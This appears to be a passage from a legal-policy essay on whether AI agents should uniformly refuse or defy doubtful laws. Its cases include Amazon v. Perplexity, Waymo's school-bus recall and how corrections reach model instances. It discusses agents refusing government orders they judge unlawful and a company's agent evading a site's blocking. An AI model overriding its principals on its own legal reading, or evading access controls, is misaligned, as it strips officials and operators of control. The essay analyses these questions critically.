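Someone has to decide which orders the agents will treat as illegal. If the developer's training settles the matter when an order's legality is doubtful, the developer may acquire a veto over government policy. Suppose a newly elected government ordered its agents to cut a benefit under a statute that might or might not permit the cut. If every agent in the department judged the order unlawful and stopped work, an unelected company would have blocked the policy, at least for a while, and ministers would have no dissenting instance to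 turn to. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They ask whether a law requiring such agents would intrude on the US president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and leave the question open.

Wrong refusals can also do serious harm. The workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues describe an autonomous weapon that is too cautious about the laws of war and declines to engage a lawful target, endangering the soldiers who rely on it. A human gunner might make the same mistake, but the rest of the unit probably wouldn't make it at the same moment.

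Letting the agents refuse outright only when an order was clearly illegal could limit the veto. In doubtful cases, an agent could state its objection and hand the task to a human official, who would either carry it out and be personally accountable for it or refuse as well. The government could then still cut the benefit. A would-be dictator with a half-plausible legal argument would need people willing to act on it, much as he would today, provided the government had kept enough trained staff to do the work without the agents.

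## Is uniform noncompliance a more efficient test of the law?

Dworkin defended disobedience partly because courts learn from it. Courts can learn from disobedience that isn't motivated by conscience, so a company could offer this defence even if its assistant has no convictions. The company could also argue that 10 million identical tax returns would settle a disputed legal question sooner and more cheaply than a few dissenting taxpayers could.

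### Lawbreaking as information

Peñalver and Katyal (2007) develop this defence for property law in *Property Outlaws*. They distinguish "acquisitive" outlaws, who break property laws to gain something, from "expressive" outlaws, who do it to send a message. They argue that both have led societies to reconsider who may own or use what. Their examples include settlers in the American West, urban squatters and the civil rights protesters who sat at segregated lunch counters. They conclude that the law should be careful not to overdeter nonviolent lawbreaking of this kind.

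In *Order with Outlaws?*, a reply from the same year, Fennell says their most compelling claim is that lawbreaking can produce useful information. People who risk a heavy penalty reveal how much they care. A violation can also show others what a different rule would look like. Some people with segregationist leanings, for example, changed their views after seeing the lunch counter protests. Finally, widespread violations can expose a fault in the legal system, although the fault may lie far from the law people are breaking.

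Authorities who could prevent every violation would lose all of this information. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, argues that perfect technological enforcement therefore impedes the development of legal systems. Schneier on Security's *The Value of Breaking the Law* gives the example of marijuana, which people in Washington and Colorado used illegally for decades before those states legalised it. If the police had caught every user from the start, voters would have had little experience that could change their minds.

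In the tax example, the legislature could learn from the 10 million returns how many people pay for their own training and what a broader credit would cost. It would learn little about how strongly anyone objects to the guidance, because most customers accept whatever the assistant drafts. Fennell warns that leniency also makes violations less informative, since a violation that carries no penalty is poor evidence of conviction. She often prefers a penalty larger than the value of what the violator took. Such a penalty tests how much the violator cares without preventing the violation, whereas a quick injunction may stop it before anyone learns from it.

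Other scholars doubt that lawbreaking usually improves the law. Garnett, in *Property In-Laws*, suspects that property outlaws tend to respond to law that is already unstable and seldom unsettle law that has become too rigid. The tax statute fits her description, because lawyers were arguing about it before the assistant filed anything. A test could still be worthwhile, but it would only settle a question lawyers had already raised.

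Lawbreaking may also change what officials enforce without changing the law. Most American drivers expect to be able to exceed the speed limit by 5 or 10 miles per hour without getting a ticket. Dorf on Law's *Property Outlaws* (2010) points out that legislators don't raise the limit to match, partly because drivers would treat the higher limit as the new baseline. The tax agency could likewise stop examining the disputed credit and leave its guidance in place. Taxpayers who followed the guidance would then be $500 worse off than those who ignored it, and no court would have decided who was right.

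### Why a uniform policy might suit a court

A lone taxpayer makes a poor test case. A lawyer is expensive, and if she has lost the receipt for her course, a judge can reject her claim without deciding what the statute means. The agency can also avoid a ruling by paying her the $500.

The assistant's identical returns avoid some of these problems. The company probably has training documents and test results that record its policy, so the agency wouldn't have to guess at 10 million people's reasons for claiming the credit. The company is easy to find, and if the litigation cost $1 million, 10 cents from each return would cover it. One ruling would settle the question for every customer if it came from a court with authority over all of them.

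Two American employment cases show how much a shared policy can matter in court. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, women who worked for the retailer alleged that it discriminated against them in pay and promotion. Their proposed class had about 1.5 million members, but Wal-Mart had given local managers broad discretion over most of these decisions. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let the women sue as a single class. By five votes to four, the justices held that the women had not identified a common question, because nothing tied together the reasons behind millions of separate decisions. The majority considered a policy of letting managers decide to be the opposite of a uniform employment practice.

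The decisions in *Mobley v. Workday* all involved software that Workday sells to many employers for screening job applications. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success, accused the company of discriminating by age, among other things. In May 2025 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin did not accept its size as a reason to keep them from learning of the case. The applicants had applied to different employers for different jobs, but they shared the question of whether Workday's recommendation system put older applicants at a disadvantage.

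The cases do differ, but partly for procedural reasons. Mobley's group is a collective action, which people must choose to join, and at that early stage it faced a more lenient test than the class in *Dukes*. Lin didn't decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday could ask her to break up the group later. Still, an AI model's interpretive policy is the kind of common cause that the women suing Wal-Mart couldn't show. It would help a company that wanted a ruling as much as it would help anyone who wanted to sue that company on behalf of millions of people.

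### Amazon v. Perplexity

The nearest real test of this kind involves Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look for a product and buy it. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

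According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to evade it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October its lawyer sent a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued on 4 November.

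The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorised computer access, and on a similar California law. The closest precedent was *Power Ventures*, in which a company used Facebook members' passwords, with their permission, to reach their accounts. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke such a company's access despite its users' permission, and that the company broke the law if it continued after a cease-and-desist letter. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before.

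Judge Maxine Chesney did so on 9 March 2026, when she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated both laws, according to an article on Mondaq, and ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order before it took effect.

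On appeal, Perplexity argued that its users were the ones accessing Amazon. It wrote in a brief, quoted in PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, that a Comet user was no more Perplexity than a Safari user was Apple. The judges who heard the case in June were unsure which comparison to use. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news agency report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker said that the law wasn't really built to consider AI and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

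On 4 August 2026 the three judges unanimously threw out the injunction, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. According to the law firm WSGR, their reasoning turned partly on how Comet works. It runs on the user's own computer, and only the browser contacts Amazon's servers. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step on the page. The judges held that giving instructions from a distance did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The assistant couldn't be the intruder either, because the statute covers access by a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". Perplexity, by contrast, had described agentic software as becoming "an assistant, an employee, an agent" in a blog post reproduced in TipRanks'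 *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, which requires courts to resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused. The Act applies in both criminal and civil cases, and a ruling for Amazon might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

The ruling was much narrower than the headlines suggested. It concerns one word, "access", and one product on one website, and it rests on the evidence before the court at an early stage of the case. The judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law for its assistant's actions, and they noted that Amazon could still control access through the terms its customers agree to. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users, whom Amazon might now try to sue instead.

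Amazon asked the court on 18 August to rehear the case, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. It also reports that Amazon had begun blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, the evening before.

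People at Perplexity decided that the assistant would keep shopping on Amazon without identifying itself, and every copy of Comet carried out that decision. No model had concluded that Amazon misread the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is also unclear whether Perplexity was defying an official reading of the law, since Amazon's letters contained only a private company's view and *Power Ventures* concerned a different technology.

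Even so, the case supports some of the claims for a uniform policy. Amazon could sue one company instead of tracking down Comet's users, and an appeals court answered one important question nine months later. Because every copy of Comet worked the same way, the judges had to analyse only one mechanism.

The dispute also produced information of the kind Fennell describes. Comet's users paid Amazon's prices, so they challenged only Amazon's power to veto a way of shopping. Fennell thinks such violations tend to be more informative than simple theft, especially when the owner controls something with no good substitute. That condition is doubtful here, because the same customers could shop on Amazon without an agent. Still, while Comet kept running, the courts could look for actual harm. Perplexity argued that eight months of use had produced no evidence of lost sales or dissatisfied customers.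 Amazon maintains that Comet provides a "significantly degraded shopping and customer service experience".

The evidence was messier than a documented policy would suggest. HaystackID, a company that handles evidence for lawsuits, points out that the records of what an agent did can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the provider's systems. If Amazon's new accusation is right and the Ninth Circuit relied on a mistaken account of how Comet works, the mistake affects the only appellate ruling on the subject. With several cases against several companies, evidence from another case might have exposed it.

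### How many violations does a test need?

Even if a uniform policy makes a good test case, that doesn't justify 10 million violations. Suppose a ruling on the tax credit would be worth $10 million to society, because people could plan and stop arguing. Suppose also that each claim has an independent 5% chance of leading to a ruling and does $500 of harm. If V is the value of a ruling, q now stands for the chance that one claim produces it, h is the harm per claim and n is the number of claims, then

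Net benefit = V[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] − hn

The chance that none of the claims leads to a ruling is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one ruling is therefore 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and any ruling after the first adds nothing.

A 5% chance of $10 million is worth $500,000, so the first claim is well worth making. The second matters only if the first fails, which happens 95% of the time, so it adds $475,000. In general, the nth claim adds Vq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ and is worth making if that exceeds $500. The 135th claim adds about $518 and the 136th about $492, so the best number of claims is 135.

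| Claims | Chance of a ruling | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | about $500,000 |
| 50 | 92% | about $9.2 million |
| 135 | 99.9% | about $9.9 million |
| 20,000 | almost 100% | $0 |
| 10 million | almost 100% | −$4.99 billion |

The best number of claims is about one for every 74,000 returns. If claims were made one at a time until the first ruling, an average of 20 would be enough, but waiting for each to succeed or fail could take decades.

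All of these figures are invented, but changing some of them makes little difference. If the ruling were worth $1 billion, the best number would rise only to 225, because a ruling is already almost certain. It would also be 225 if the ruling were worth $10 million and each claim did only $5 of harm.

The harm per claim is the weakest assumption. A $500 refund moves money from the treasury to a taxpayer and doesn't destroy it. If the taxpayers' reading is correct, each claim gives someone what the legislature promised. An official who thought both readings equally likely, and wrongly withholding $500 as bad as wrongly paying it, might put the average harm at roughly the cost of the paperwork. If the harm were zero, the formula would give no reason to limit the number of claims.

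People would still have a reason to start small if those who left the credit out could claim it after a test case succeeded. American taxpayers, for example, generally have three years from filing to ask for a refund. Waiting would then delay their refunds, whereas 10 million claims based on a mistaken reading would leave the agency trying to recover $5 billion. The formula also ignores the overload described earlier, which makes the harm per claim rise with the number of claims.

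The company might object that officials could ignore 135 claims worth $67,500, but not $5 billion. That is plausible, and it would mean that each claim in a small test had a much lower chance of producing a ruling. If that chance were 0.1% per claim, the best number of claims would be 2,995, which would give a 95% chance of success and is still only about 0.03% of 10 million.

A single obstacle may also block every identical claim. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agency will quietly pay every claim to avoid a ruling, and that otherwise each claim has a 10% chance of producing one. The average chance per claim is still 5%, but no number of claims can raise the probability of a ruling above 50%, and the best number of claims falls to 66. Claims from different people, some of whom would refuse a settlement on principle, might produce a ruling even if millions of identical claims did not.

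### What identical cases leave out

The 10 million returns all concern people who took a course on their own initiative. If human preparers had filed the disputed claims, the claimants might have included a nurse whose hospital recommended a course but didn't require it, and a welder who would have lost his job without a new certificate. A judge who saw these cases might find a sensible rule between the agency's reading and the taxpayers'. If she saw only the assistant's returns, she might accept one of the two readings in full and leave cases like the nurse's and the welder's to later judges.

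The Ninth Circuit tied its ruling closely to Comet's design, which avoided too broad a rule but left much of the wider question unsettled. Courts might well treat an agent differently if it runs on its provider's own computers and contacts Amazon from there, and WSGR advises companies to avoid such direct connections. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, thinks the decision could give developers a powerful incentive to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices. Comet's design may thus become standard because it happened to reach an appeals court first.

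A uniform policy can also narrow the arguments. The tax company would probably hire one legal team and present one theory of the statute. If its lawyers overlooked the best argument, or conceded a point because it didn't affect their client, everyone who relied on the same reading could suffer. Separate taxpayers would have made worse arguments on average, but one of them might have found what the company's lawyers missed.

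American judges and lawyers call the gradual development of a legal question through several courts "percolation". A federal appeals court's ruling normally binds only the lower courts in its own region, so other appeals courts can criticise its answer and reach a different one. The Supreme Court often waits for such a disagreement before taking a case. By then it can compare several opinions and see how each rule has worked. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the justices relied on this practice when they held that the federal government, after losing to one party, could usually argue the same legal issue again against another. They feared that otherwise the first final decision would stop the law on that issue from developing.

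*Power Ventures* shows that an early decision can affect technology its judges had no reason to consider. The ruling concerned access to Facebook accounts, but ten years later it led Chesney to block a different kind of software. The Ninth Circuit's opinion is now the early decision on AI shopping agents. Courts elsewhere in the country are free to disagree with it, but developers may have built their products around it before any of those courts can rule.

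Percolation also has drawbacks. While courts disagree, people in different states live under different versions of the same federal law, and some of them are harmed by mistakes that a quicker ruling would have corrected. The courts also aren't fully independent, because later judges read the earlier opinions and often see similar briefs.

A uniform policy doesn't have to prevent percolation. The agency could challenge identical returns in several regions, before different judges. This would give the Supreme Court more than one opinion to compare, although it wouldn't supply cases like the nurse's or the welder's. The greater danger is that, with $5 billion at stake each year, the agency and the company would both press for a quick final answer, and the first court to rule might have more influence than its reasoning deserved.

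### Does mass reliance put pressure on courts?

A court may find it harder to reject a practice once millions of people depend on it. If so, a company could improve its chances by spreading its reading of the law as widely as possible before a judge considers it, and the test would partly measure the company's reach.

The Perplexity case offers some support for this worry. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges' opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The judges also worried about users' criminal liability, a concern McCarthy connects with the rapid adoption of AI agents. At the June hearing, one judge had raised the "unintended consequences" of upholding Chesney's order, according to Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026).

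But American courts have to consider the public interest before granting an injunction, and the rule of lenity would have mattered even if Comet had only a few users. The judges based their main conclusion on the meaning of "access". Nothing in their reasoning suggests that they would have ruled for Amazon if Comet had been less popular, so the case is weak evidence that mass reliance puts pressure on courts.

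Courts reached opposite results in two older copyright disputes over widespread practices. In 1984 the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that people could lawfully use Sony's Betamax recorders to tape television programmes and watch them later. Millions of households owned video recorders by then, and the majority remarked that Congress, which represented the millions who watched television, had never clearly forbidden the practice. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the file-sharing service Napster, even though it had tens of millions of users. The judges thought Napster's users were probably infringing copyright and harming the market for music, whereas the film studios in the Sony case had failed to prove that home taping did them much harm.

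Judges don't uphold a practice they consider clearly unlawful just because many people rely on it, but mass reliance might influence them in a close case. It would therefore matter most where the law is doubtful, because doubtful laws produce close cases.

In the tax example, the pressure could work in either direction. A judge might hesitate to tell 10 million people that they owe the government $500 they have already spent, or to approve a reading that would cost the treasury $5 billion every year. Neither consequence bears on what the legislature meant by "training necessary to a worker's occupation". If the company had claimed the credit on only 135 returns, rejecting its reading would mean asking those taxpayers to repay a total of $67,500.

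## When a court rules, do all the instances change?

The argument that a uniform policy tests the law efficiently assumes that correcting one model corrects all its instances. If a court rejected the taxpayers' reading, the company would update the assistant, and every later return would omit the credit. A dispute over driverless taxis and school buses in the United States suggests that such a correction can be harder than it sounds, even for a company that accepts the rule and controls every vehicle.

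### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and to stay stopped while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, in Atlanta, a driverless car run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that had dealt with Tesla's rolling stops, opened an investigation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document opening the investigation, cites only this incident. But because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. That inference is much safer when all the cars run the same software.

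In Austin, Texas, school bus cameras were recording more violations. In November, the city's school district told Waymo that it had counted 19 since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district demanded that Waymo suspend its service when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo "disagreed", a district official says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had a software fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

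Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

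Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the company installed it on every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall. Waymo owned all the vehicles, so it didn't have to persuade anyone to accept the update. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo also believed its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers do.

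The violations continued. Early in December the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, but the district had still counted 24 violations by mid-January. Education Week (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation that month.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations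 since March". St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that the company also said it would answer the agency's questions and that it supported further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time.

### What went wrong with the correction

Waymo's cars were failing to do what Waymo wanted, so this was not principled noncompliance. The company did not argue that the law allowed its cars to pass. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo manager, said in an interview reported by Good Morning America that operating safely wasn't enough and that the cars had to follow "the rules of the road". The case therefore doesn't show how a company would respond to a ruling it disagreed with, but it is useful because the conditions for a correction were unusually good.

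The recall query doesn't show that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept its total count confidential, and most incidents can occur after a fix even if it works fairly well. Suppose Waymo's cars had passed two buses a week in the eight weeks before 17 November, and one every two weeks in the 36 or so school weeks since. That would be 16 violations before the fix and 18 after it, even though the weekly rate fell by three quarters.

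Austin's figures also suggest partial success. The district counted 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year and five in the next eight weeks, which included holidays. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to between 0.6 and 1, depending on how the holidays are counted. The numbers are small, and nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

One later violation had a cause outside the driving software that the recall had changed. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human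 drivers also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary, but they illustrate how a company can correct the driving software in every car and still see the same violation, because other parts of the system also affect what a car does.

Human drivers break this law far more often in total. Before Austin put cameras on its buses in 2024, the district saw 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year. It now sees a little over 7,000, and the official in charge of its buses attributes the drop to fewer repeat offenders. Fines apparently change the behavior of one driver at a time, whereas a citation to Waymo could in principle have led to a correction across the whole fleet. It may have done so to some extent, but the engineers corrected only the fault they had found.

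Waymo has sometimes corrected its cars by keeping them out of situations they handle badly. Banning the cars from a type of road is crude, but it is easier to verify than a change in their judgment. When the cars drove into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). Another NHTSA notice says that Waymo restricted freeway driving as an interim remedy because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. The cars were on freeways again by October, and the company counted 11 more incidents involving closed lanes by 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo has now recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the construction-zone problem and stopped freeway trips until it has a better solution.

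### Correcting a language model

The fastest way for a developer to change how its language model treats a disputed law is to add an instruction to the text that every instance receives, such as "Do not claim the training credit unless an employer ordered the course". A developer that runs the model on its own servers could do this within hours. But models don't follow instructions perfectly, and the Aithos Foundation's agents often broke EU law even after the researchers told them to obey it. A tax assistant without conflicting orders would probably do much better, but an instruction that worked on 98% of 10 million returns would still leave 200,000 unlawful claims, as many as the tax agency can examine in a year.

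Retraining changes the model's tendencies, so the correction no longer depends on an instruction reaching each instance. It takes longer, and its effects are harder to confine. A model that has learned not to claim this credit might still claim a state credit with the same wording, or it might start deferring to agencies on questions where no court has ruled. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues found that methods for changing single facts inside a model often failed to change other facts that depended on them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The models they tested are old, and a tendency to read statutes a certain way isn't a single fact, but the experiment is a reason to test related questions after any correction.

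A developer can also amend its specification, but this has little effect on instances already running unless they read the document as they work, or until the developer trains the model on the new version.

For a dedicated tax product, the most reliable correction may be a check in ordinary software, outside the model. It could block any return that claimed the credit without an employer's letter attached, much as Waymo stopped freeway trips. A general-purpose agent that fills in forms on a government website has no such check, because its developer can't anticipate every form.

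A language model can read a court's order, but someone has to decide how far the order extends. If the court held that training is "necessary" only when an employer requires it, the developer would have to choose whether the model should read "necessary" the same way in a law on student grants.

Old versions are another obstacle, because businesses often keep using the version on which they tested their product. A new one might behave differently in ways they haven't checked. The developer can withdraw the old version from its servers, but doing so breaks some customers' products. If the developer has released the weights, it can only publish a corrected model and hope that people install it. Businesses may also have fine-tuned their copies, so a correction designed for the original might not work on those copies.

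A court or regulator could find out how far a correction had reached by asking the questions that NHTSA put to Waymo. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked whether Waymo had withdrawn the unmodified system from operation and when, whether the modified part could be interchanged with earlier versions, and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a rate of violations. It also asked whether Waymo believed that its approach complied with each applicable law, and on what basis. A developer engaged in principled noncompliance would have to disclose its interpretive policy to answer that question.

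### One judge and every instance

The better these corrections work, the more it matters which rulings trigger them. In the ninth question of their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine that a single federal trial judge could change how every law-following AI interprets the law. Even if every judge acted in good faith, one judge's unusual legal philosophy or mistake would spread to all the agents at once and do more harm than it would in a decentralised system. People would also put more pressure on judges to use this power as AI agents did more important work.

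A federal district judge's decision binds the parties to the case, but other judges, even in the same courthouse, may decide the same question differently. A developer could accidentally give a trial judge far more power than that by training its model to treat the most recent ruling as the law. One judge in Ohio could then change 10 million tax returns, most of them filed by people who live far from Ohio.

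O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to hear any dispute about the law governing such agents. They cite a precedent in election law, where Congress has assigned certain cases to three-judge panels because these cases need unusual public acceptance. But the chief judge of the region's appeals court picks the members of those panels, at least one of whom must be an appeals judge, so they are not random national samples.

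Suppose one trial judge in ten would adopt an eccentric reading of the tax statute. A party that can choose where to sue may be able to find such a judge. If a lottery assigns a single judge, the chance of an eccentric ruling is 10%. With three judges drawn independently, at least two must hold the eccentric view, and the chance is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. The lottery does much of the work, and the extra judges do the rest.

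The panel doesn't protect against a mistake that most judges would make. If the statute were so badly drafted that 60% of judges would misread it, a random panel of three would misread it about 65% of the time, slightly more often than a single judge. An appeal could correct the mistake, but O'Keefe and colleagues propose the panel only for the first decision and don't describe what should come next. Appeals in the election cases usually go straight to the Supreme Court. The same route would be quick here but would allow no percolation.

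The United States already uses a lottery for some challenges to federal regulations. When opponents challenge the same agency order in several appeals courts within ten days, a judicial panel draws one of those courts at random to hear all the cases. In November 2021 the appeals court in New Orleans blocked a rule that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or regularly tested. The lottery then sent the cases to the appeals court in Cincinnati, where two of three judges lifted the block. The Supreme Court blocked the rule again in January 2022.

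The lottery prevented either side from choosing the court, but the outcome still depended on which court was drawn. The legal position also changed three times in about ten weeks, so a developer that retrained its model after each decision would barely have finished one correction before needing to reverse it. That favours training the model to follow authoritative rulings in general, and keeping the current rulings in text that the developer can replace the same day. But the correction then depends on how faithfully the instances follow that text.

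### When courts disagree

The assistant might face conflicting rulings while the tax question moves through the courts. Suppose the appeals court for a region with 2 million of the assistant's returns has accepted the taxpayers' reading, and the court for another region, with 3 million returns, has rejected it. No court has ruled for the other 5 million, so the agency's guidance remains the official reading there.

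| Policy | Claims | Claims that the local appeals court has rejected | Customers denied a credit that their local appeals court allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim everywhere | 10 million | 3 million | 0 |
| Claim nowhere | 0 | 0 | 2 million |
| Follow the local court, and the agency where no court has ruled | 2 million | 0 | 0 |

If all instances followed a single national rule, they would either disobey one court or cost customers in the other region $1 billion. Following the local court avoids both problems, and national institutions already do something similar. The US Tax Court hears cases from the whole country, and since *Golsen v. Commissioner* (1970) it has followed the precedent of whichever appeals court would hear the appeal, even when it disagrees. The Social Security Administration can accept an unfavourable appeals court decision for claimants in that court's region while keeping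 its own reading elsewhere.

So instances can all follow the same policy and still act differently in different places. If they all applied the rule "follow the court that governs this taxpayer", the returns they prepared would vary with the taxpayer's address. Waymo's cars also have to adjust to local law, because states differ on when a driver on the far side of a divided road must stop for a school bus. NHTSA asked the company whether its approach to school buses varied by location.

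Adapting instances to local rulings is harder when an action has no obvious location. A customer in Texas might use an agent running on a server in Virginia to buy something from a company in Washington state, and it could be unclear which court's reading governs the purchase. A developer might then sensibly follow the stricter reading if the harm would be hard to undo, as with releasing medical records, and the more permissive one if the customer could return the goods.

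### Orders that protect only the people who sued

Until 2025, a single trial judge could sometimes stop the federal government from applying a policy to anyone in the country. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such "universal injunctions" probably exceed the authority Congress has given the federal courts. The case arose from President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, which judges in three states had blocked nationwide. The justices didn't decide whether the order was constitutional. They held that an injunction may go no further than needed to give complete relief to the people who sued.

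Suppose one of the assistant's customers sued the tax agency and won. A judge could order the agency to honour her $500 claim, but generally not the claims of the other 9,999,999 customers. American tax cases mostly worked this way already, because federal law bars most lawsuits to block the collection of a tax, and a taxpayer normally sues for her own refund. If the company instructed every instance to follow the ruling, it would give the ruling the nationwide effect that the Supreme Court said in *CASA* the judge couldn't give it. *CASA* limits what judges may order and doesn't forbid a company to do this. O'Keefe and colleagues' ninth question also covers what developers choose to copy.

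An order against the company, by contrast, could change what every instance does. If the agency sued and won, complete relief for the agency might require the company to stop claiming the credit on any return. The injunction that Amazon briefly won against Perplexity likewise protected only one plaintiff but would have kept every copy of Comet's assistant out of Amazon's store. After *CASA*, one trial judge can therefore still halt a model's noncompliance across the country, but a judge who thinks the model is right usually can't protect all its users. A company that wins its test case might have to wait for other courts to adopt the ruling one by one.

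A class action would reduce the imbalance because it makes everyone in the class a party to the case. The justices left that option open, and within two weeks a judge in New Hampshire had provisionally approved a class of children affected by the citizenship order and blocked the order for all of them. Ten million people with the same disputed credit on their returns would have the kind of common question that the women suing Wal-Mart lacked, although tax law has its own requirements for refund claims. If the class lost, however, the judgment would normally bind all its members.

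## How could an AI policy test a doubtful law without breaking it everywhere?

A company that wants a court to rule on the tax credit doesn't have to claim it on all 10 million returns. The table compares five other designs, again assuming that each claim or lawsuit has an independent 5% chance of producing a ruling. The text below explains the other figures.

| Design | Departures from the official reading | Chance of a ruling | Who bears the risk | How it could fail |
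|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply and report | None | 40% if ten customers sue | Customers, who go without $500 | Nobody acts on the reports |
| Claim and disclose | 10 million | Almost 100% | The treasury, for up to $5 billion | Disclosures swamp the agency and the courts |
| Consenting test cases | 135, or none if volunteers sue for refunds | 99.9% | Volunteers, unless the company covers their costs | The agency pays the volunteers to avoid a ruling |
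| Dissent by lottery | 200,000 | Almost 100% | Customers whom the lottery selects | Customers try again until they win |
| Restored variety | 1 million to 9 million | Almost 100% | Customers who claim, and the treasury | Similar models or a default setting produce one answer anyway |

### Comply and report

The most cautious assistant would leave the credit off every return. It would tell each customer that it had left the credit off, why the statute might allow it and how to claim it later. The developer would send the tax agency a single report covering all the returns, since an agency would probably filter out 10 million separate messages. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already invites the public each year to suggest questions for its guidance to address.

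The workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues describe how researchers have drawn legal arguments as graphs that connect each conclusion to the steps supporting it. Such a graph could make the report easier to check, because an official could find the exact step she rejected. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect AI agents to need human lawyers in some situations, but warn that consulting one on every legal question would make agents much less efficient. Here the developer could consult lawyers once and use their advice for every return.

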